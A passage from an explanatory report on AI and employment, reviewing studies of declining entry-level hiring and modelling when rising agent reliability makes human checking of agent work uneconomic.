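To separate the two, researchers need to compare jobs that are equally suited to remote work but differ in their exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues did something like this in their first paper on the subject, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), and found that the result did not come only from jobs suited to remote work. They also compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hit all of a firm's staff equally. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks, and didn't appear where they used it mainly to help them with their work.

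So remote work is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could explain part of it. A change in how firms train beginners may not affect every job in a firm equally, so comparing workers within one firm doesn't rule it out. Slower hiring after the 2021–22 boom could have a similar effect.

Research on workers of all ages has found much smaller effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Their data end before agents became common. An average across all workers could also hide a drop in entry-level hiring, so the two results don't contradict each other.

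Unreliable agents might reduce demand for junior workers more than for senior ones. If an agent drafts the work and somebody has to check it, the firm needs fewer people to write drafts but still needs people who can spot mistakes, a skill most of them learned by writing drafts.

### How much time institutions have

Slow adoption seems to give schools, governments and firms time to adjust. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, expects enormous inertia to delay any complete change in society, according to Dnes.bg. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) argues that even if all progress stopped, the effects of existing AI would take more than a decade to work through institutions and labour markets. It gives no calculation for that estimate, but electricity's effects took longer than a decade.

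Gradual improvement in agents can change jobs abruptly. In the quarterly account example, a check costs $25 and a missed mistake costs $1,000. As the agent's success rate rises from 80% to 97%, the cost of an accepted result falls smoothly from $79 to $49, and the clerk still checks every account. Above about 97%, checking costs more than the mistakes it prevents, so the firm saves money by dropping the check, and the clerk's part of the job disappears. Data on her employment alone would not have shown that this was about to happen.

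A better model could also ease several of the limits at once. A more reliable agent costs less to use because it needs fewer retries and less checking, and it may also keep more accurate notes. If a firm had rejected agents for three separate reasons, one new release might remove all three.

Firms would still reach that point at different times. If a missed mistake cost $10,000, the check would be worth keeping until the agent succeeded about 99.7% of the time. Improving from 97% to that level means making a tenth as many mistakes, which would take more than three years if the error rate halved every year. Companies may take even longer to trust agents. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a record time horizon won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

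Across the whole economy, change spread over several years looks more likely than a sudden break, unless AI research speeds up as much as AI Futures expects. Change could be much faster in a single occupation, particularly where mistakes do little harm and every firm buys the same few models. A government that waits for a steady rise in unemployment before it prepares may get little warning in those occupations. The fall in hiring of young workers might be an early sign, but only if AI is causing it.
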